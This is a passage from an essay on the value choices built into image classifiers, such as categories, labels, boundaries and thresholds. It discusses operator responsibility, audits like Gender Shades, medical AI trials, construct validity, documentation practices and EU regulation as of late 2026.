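The opposing view starts from the decision to deploy. Even if nobody chose the exact boundary, somebody chose to use this model on people's pictures and could have used another. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that accuracy alone does not single out one model, so it cannot fully justify using the one a developer happens to have. They ask why a bank should refuse someone a loan based on one model when an equally accurate model would have approved it. They conclude that the freedom to choose among models brings a burden to justify the choice.

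Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn this into a legal argument. American civil rights law covers practices with a "disparate impact", meaning that they disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Companies often assume that reducing such an impact must also reduce accuracy. But if many models are equally accurate, there is almost always one that performs as well and discriminates less, and developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They argue that the law should therefore require companies to make a reasonable search before they deploy a model, and to show in court that they did. As of 2024, no court had addressed this question. The proposal covers employment, housing and credit, so it does not apply to hiding a holiday photograph, though the moral reasoning may carry over.

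An invented example shows how far that reasoning goes. Two filters classify the same 2,000 harmless beach photographs, half of women and half of men, and each makes 120 mistakes. Filter A wrongly flags 90 women and 30 men. Filter B wrongly flags 62 women and 58 men. An operator who has seen these figures and deploys A has accepted that women bear three quarters of the mistakes, and cannot defend this by pointing to accuracy. (The operator should first repeat the comparison on new pictures, because differences between training runs can be luck.)

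A single person's complaint is weaker. A woman whom A flags may say that B would have passed her photograph, but after a switch to B, at least 28 men could say that A would have passed theirs. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a mathematical argument that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. If using a model wronged everyone whom an equally good model would have treated better, using nearly any imperfect model would wrong somebody.

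The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate one. By that argument, neither the men whom B flags nor the women whom A flags have lost anything the operator owed them. But the operator can tell the men that it uses B because B spreads the mistakes almost evenly. It has no similar reason to give the women for using A.

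If the operator never compared the results for women and men, it seems wrong to call the pattern of errors its position. A driver who pulls out without looking has no view about cyclists, but is still to blame for hitting one. Similarly, an operator who skips an ordinary test can be responsible for the errors without being committed to them. If someone then shows the operator the figures and it carries on as before, it holds the position that the pattern is acceptable.

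It can be hard to tell a tacit value judgement from thoughtlessness, as an example from the history of photography shows. Photo laboratories used to calibrate colours with a standard card that showed a white woman, and pictures of people with darker skin often came out in the wrong shades. Miller thinks this may reveal a tacit judgement about which customers mattered, but thoughtlessness would have produced the same pictures, at least until customers complained.

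People can disagree about how much testing we can expect. Comparing results for women and men takes little work if the test pictures are labeled by gender, but nobody can check every possible group.

It also matters who is able to look for a better model. Black, Koepke and colleagues place the duty to search on the companies that rely on algorithms, partly because developers are best placed to do it. That fits a lender that builds its own model, but Bluesky buys its scores from Hive. Bluesky can move a threshold, add human review or change supplier, but it cannot retrain the network. Only Hive can do that, and Hive does not decide what happens to a picture on Bluesky.

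The third premise therefore needs to be narrower. An embedded value choice is an operator's commitment if the operator has adopted a rule for the cases the choice affects, or knows how the choice affects them and deploys the classifier anyway. This is true even if the operator had no equally accurate alternative, since it could have used no classifier at all. But if an equally accurate alternative was available, the commitment is much harder to defend.

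### From the label set to the threshold

Many definitions in a label set are commitments under this narrower premise, at least where they concern people. Hive takes a position in its rule about chests, and anyone can ask Hive to defend it. An operator who has read the rule and hides whatever Hive calls explicit is also committed to it. Missing categories are less clear cases. Facebook left out gender on purpose and gave its reasons. An operator who used CLIP without a "child" category would at first have had no position on toddlers, but would have taken one by keeping the list of categories after seeing the results by age.

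Training labels vary more in whether they express commitments. Ages copied from records do not. Labels such as "explicit" contain judgements, but the client who wrote the instructions should usually answer for them, rather than the annotators. A developer who settles disagreements by majority vote has also adopted a rule, even if it was the default setting. But if women would have answered differently from men and nobody measured this, the makeup of the panel affects the labels without expressing a position.

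The decision boundary is mostly not a commitment, because no one could say what position its exact shape is supposed to express. A known pattern of error can be one. Leu and colleagues found that three filters wrongly flagged women more often than men. An operator who knows this about its filter and keeps using it accepts the difference, while one who has never checked may only be careless. When a general model follows a written policy, the policy is a commitment. But if the policy is unclear and two models apply it differently, the operator has no position on the disputed pictures until it notices the difference and picks a model.

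The threshold is the clearest case of the four, because somebody entered the number and the operator can change it without retraining anything. Ward (2021) reads the argument from inductive risk as a claim that scientists need values to *justify* how much evidence they require, which helps explain why a justification is due here. Bluesky may never have weighed the two kinds of mistake when it set its threshold for self-harm, but the threshold is still a rule about when to act, and Bluesky can owe people a reason for it even if it has none. As with the height of Moses's bridges, several explanations fit the number, and somebody would have to ask the people who set it to find out which is true.

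## What audits of image classifiers examine

Bowker and Star's account explains why people stop noticing the choices in a classification, but it cannot show that nobody has examined them. For a given classifier, only the record of tests and reviews can show whether anyone has. Several published audits have examined the category boundaries of image classifiers, so the more useful question is which part of a boundary each audit covered.

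What an audit of an image classifier examines depends on what counts as an audit. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and laws may use the term for either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous independent review. The strict definition requires an outside examiner, so ImageNet's cleanup does not quite qualify, because two of the collection's creators took part. Crawford and Paglen were outsiders, but they wrote a critique of the collection rather than measuring it against a criterion.

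### Gender Shades and the retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside test of commercial image classifiers, examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017 that labelled faces as male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so a high score on them was weak evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist graded the members' skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker".

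| Share misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the bottom row would not have known that darker-skinned women were 21% of the people pictured but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

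The pattern was the same among the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution and showed people with a wide range of skin tones. Everyone Microsoft's service misclassified in that group was a darker-skinned woman. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, although the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They could not check this because none of the companies said what data it had used.

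The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within about six months of hearing the results. In a retest in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The retest added services from Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, and no lighter-skinned men.

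Public naming probably caused much of the improvement, since Microsoft and IBM both referred to the study when they announced their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured those two services in 2017. The original paper contained enough information to rebuild the test, so the companies may also have tuned their services to this kind of photograph.

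A classifier's measured error rate can depend heavily on the confidence threshold. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, counting only answers with a confidence above 99%. Outside researchers counted every answer in their retest and found an error rate of 17.0%. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who acts on every answer should expect a rate closer to 17.0%. In 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned no confidence scores, so their customers could not have chosen a threshold.

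The closest recent equivalents test other categories. NIST continues to test age estimators, and several research groups have tested filters for explicit images. IBM left the face analysis market in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces.

### Medical classifiers

Makers of medical classifiers often have to state what performance counts as good enough before anyone tests the product. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and in 2018 it became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the picture. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the study behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.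 The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics, and a separate reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images than the software received.

The trial's designers set the pass marks in advance. The software had to find more than 85% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It found 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The pass marks are a written record of how many mistakes of each kind the designers considered tolerable, so a critic who thinks missing 15% of cases is too many can dispute that figure.

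The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a risk-score threshold together with the action it triggered. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. In results published in 2025 and 2026, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and required 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group than in the ordinary group (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000).

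This is much stronger evidence than an error rate on stored pictures, because it covers what happened to patients. But the trial compared two whole procedures, so it does not show that 10 was a better cut-off than 9. It also could not show which of the extra cancers would ever have made a woman ill. Doctors call the detection of harmless cancers overdiagnosis. It is a problem with the category of cancer, because a biopsy can confirm that something is cancer without showing that it needed to be found.

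Most medical classifiers have had less scrutiny than these two. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices it approved from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups. Outsiders could not tell whether the FDA had seen more evidence than it published.

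### Who has examined what

The next table covers published examinations. A company may have checked its labels privately, so "none known" is weaker than "none".

| Classifier | Label set | Training labels | Decision boundary | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | Outside researchers have criticised the two categories | None known for the commercial services | Tested from outside in 2017 and 2018 | Hidden from customers of two of the three services in 2017 |
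| Age from faces | Legislatures set the age limits | Records can supply them, but few outsiders have seen the training data | NIST tests it repeatedly | NIST reports the errors at several cut-offs |
| Explicit pictures | Critics have disputed the definitions, but no systematic audit is known | None known for the commercial filters | Journalists and researchers have tested it | Majumdar and colleagues tested the results of Bluesky's |
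| Diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR) | Doctors' existing scale for grading the disease | None known | Tested in a trial before approval | Fixed before the trial, which tested it against stated minimums |

Outsiders have tested a classifier's decision boundary more often than any other part of it, even though nobody can read the boundary. Anyone who can buy access to a service can send it pictures and count the answers without the company's help. Such a test samples the boundary at only a few thousand points. The training labels would be easy to read, but companies rarely let anyone see them.

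### Why accuracy tests miss bad categories

An auditor has to decide which answers are correct before calculating an error rate. An accuracy audit can therefore show that a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, but not that its categories are badly drawn.

Suppose a filter hides explicit pictures, following the rule that a visible female nipple makes a picture explicit and a male one does not. It applies this rule perfectly to 500 pictures of topless women and 500 of shirtless men on the same beach. Its error rate is 0% for both groups, so it passes any test of equal accuracy, but it hides every picture of the women and none of the men. Someone who thinks this is unfair is objecting to the rule itself, so improving accuracy would not address the objection.

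Buolamwini and Gebru recognized this limit in their own test. They used two categories because the services did, and called that view of gender "reductionist". None of the companies explained whether its labels referred to biological sex or gender identity. The researchers decided the correct label for each politician from the person's name, title and appearance, so they measured how well the services' labels matched the person's public presentation.

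*How Computers See Gender* (2019), by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, found different errors by using people's own descriptions of their gender as the correct answers. The descriptions came from hashtags that people had put on their Instagram photographs. The services tested were right about nearly all the women and men who were not transgender, but they labelled transgender men as women up to 38% of the time. They were wrong about every non-binary person because they could answer only "male" or "female", an error that a test with the same two categories for its correct answers could not have shown.

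### Examining the category itself

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach set out what such an examination involves in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They borrow from the social sciences the idea of a construct, something that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Health need is one example. A program used in American hospitals estimated patients' need for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' need. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

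Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) separately. Four of these aspects, as well as reliability, can be applied to the category "explicit" using existing evidence.

| Property | Question about "explicit" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would another panel give the same labels? | In simulations, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 of 300 sexual pictures that panels of men passed |
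| Content validity | Is there an agreed meaning, and does the definition cover it? | Published definitions treat women's and men's chests differently, and people dispute this |
| Convergent validity | Do different measures of the same thing agree? | Three filters disagreed on 83 of 143 artworks that platforms had censored |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score also track things it should not? | A bra raised a man's "racy" score from under 22% to 97% |
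| Consequential validity | What happens to people when someone uses the measure? | Few published figures |

The evidence comes from different filters, so the table isn't an assessment of any one product. But it shows that examining a category is mostly ordinary empirical work, since most of the rows require only pictures, raters and access to the filter.

Content validity is harder to assess, because people can disagree about what a word should mean even when they agree on all the facts. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested, and include fairness among them. An auditor can report that a platform's definition of "explicit" differs from its users', and by how much. Which definition should count is a political question, and the auditor can only make sure that someone has to answer it.

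Microsoft's withdrawal of its face features is an example of a company responding to objections about what a classifier measures. By August 2018, the accuracy gap between groups in its gender classifier was down to 1.5 points, so poor accuracy on that test was not an obvious reason to drop the feature four years later. When Microsoft explained the decision, it mentioned privacy and the lack of agreement on what "emotions" means.

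### Datasheets and model cards

Bowker and Star wanted classifications to keep traces of how people had made them. Two standard documents in machine learning could keep such traces. One is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It asks a dataset's creators questions such as why they made it, who collected and labelled the data, and whether they kept the raw version. The other is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It states what a model is for and how accurate it is for different groups, and it has a place for the decision threshold and the reasons for choosing it.

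A full datasheet and model card would give researchers much of the information they have had to piece together from outside, including who labelled the pictures. They would still fall short of what Bowker and Star ask for, because neither template has a specific place to record which alternatives the makers rejected or who objected. An author could truthfully write that five raters labelled each picture by majority vote, and a reader would not learn that the client had overruled a reviewer on how to label a certain kind of picture.

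Many of these documents are also incomplete. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed the documentation of 7,433 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every section that the site recommends, compared with 8% of those with no downloads. The low figure is less worrying because the popular datasets matter most, but a section can be filled in and still leave out the important choice.

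In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined how the makers of 92 image databases used for face analysis had defined race and gender. The makers rarely gave a source for their definitions, and those who had labelled people by race or gender rarely described how they did it. This directly supports the prediction that the choices behind categories become hard to trace. However, the study covers only research databases from before 2020, and outsiders cannot check the companies' own collections in the same way.

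The sociologist Alondra Nelson argues in *Field Theory* (2026) that AI systems are opaque largely because commercial incentives make opacity profitable. This is plausible for labels and thresholds, since a company that paid for labels presumably has the instructions it sent to the annotators and could publish them. It's less plausible for the decision boundary, which no company could write out even if it wanted to.

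### Testing behaviour or recording choices

Researchers disagree about whether it's better to test a system from outside or to record how people built it. Bechmann and Bowker report that the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors object to outside tests because they come after the fact, and the system, its surroundings and its users may change too quickly between tests. Kroll and his co-authors consider tests without inside access the least powerful way to understand an algorithm, and want developers to design for accountability from the start. Bechmann and Bowker share that aim, but they also want developers to decide in advance which groups to protect and then test for discrimination against them.

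*Auditing AI* (2026), a short book by Nelson and ten co-authors, argues for testing AI systems from the outside. Computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, one of the co-authors, explains the approach in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). An auditor probes a system systematically, measures its outputs and infers how it works and whom it affects, usually without the company's cooperation. Metaxa describes a lawyer negotiating with a large social media company over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The company said it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement. Metaxa told the lawyer that both were possible and listed the evaluations he should ask for.

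Gender Shades gives some support to both sides. Its figures were out of date within months, as Kroll and colleagues would expect, because the companies replaced the systems. But the audit was one reason they did so, and repeating it only required running the same test again.

Outside tests can reveal features of a learned boundary that documentation would miss, because documentation can only record choices that somebody made. Nobody at Microsoft decided that a bra should make a man's photograph racy, so even complete documentation would not have included it, but a journalist found it by testing a few photographs of himself. However, outside tests don't reveal causes. An outsider who finds that a filter flags more women than men cannot tell whether the labels, the earlier training or the random seed is responsible, because separating them requires retraining the model.

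An early case from *Auditing AI* shows the two methods working together. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a computer system that travel agents later used to book flights. Competing airlines noticed that their flights were missing from its search results and compiled data to show the pattern. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, the president of American Airlines did not deny it. A review of the book, HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), recounts his testimony that favouring the company's own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. The Board eventually banned the practice. The rivals' data had revealed the bias, but it took testimony to establish that the company intended it.

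An audit can also lead people to question the criterion a system uses. The book's other early example is LYFT, a system for deciding which patients should get a donated kidney first, based on predicted years of life gained from a transplant. According to HASTAC, auditors compared its results by age, gender, region and race, and asked which predictors it used and why. The unequal results started a debate about who ought to get the chance to live longer and what the system should measure.

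### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that applies to image classifiers, but much of it is not yet in force. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

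| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race and certain other traits from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including biometric categorisation | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The first of these rules removes categories from the label set. Its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers systems that sort individual people by biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include gender or age, so the ban would not have stopped the services in *Gender Shades*.

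The ban makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines give the example of sorting medical images by skin colour to make diagnoses more accurate. The exception also helps auditors, who have to label groups to compare results between them. The 2026 amendment also lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Operators can therefore no longer simply cite European law as the reason they have never compared their results by ethnicity.

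The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's first bans a year after they took effect.

The preamble to the amendment that newly bans generating intimate images counts exposed "female breasts, nipples or areolae" as intimate parts and does not mention men's. Hive's rule makes the same distinction, but here a legislature made it in a public document, with exceptions for medical images and a stated purpose of protecting women in particular. Someone who disagrees therefore knows who decided and can look up the reasons. The preamble also lists content classification and filtering among the safeguards that makers of image generators could use, so the ban may increase demand for explicit-picture filters.

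The European Commission's *Article 10* will require developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for design choices, the origin of the data, labelling and cleaning. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to a requirement for construct validity. If developers take this seriously, they will give training labels the attention these have so far lacked.

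The duty does not cover filters for explicit pictures, because they are not on the list of high-risk uses. For most listed uses, the European Commission's *Article 43* lets the provider check its own compliance through internal control, which is not an audit in the strict sense. Providers of biometric systems can avoid outside assessment only if they have applied the official technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the Act's standards had appeared, on quality management. If the others are not ready by December 2027, biometric classifiers will generally need assessment by an outside body.

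The Digital Services Act, another European law, covers some of the filters. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their duties, and to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. It does not require the auditor to assess whether "explicit" is a well-drawn category.

Requiring audits may not produce many of them. Since 2023, New York City employers that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit, but the Ada Lovelace Institute could find only about 20 that had done so. The law's definition of the tools it covered was narrow and easy to get around, and an employer whose audit found bias did not have to stop using the tool.
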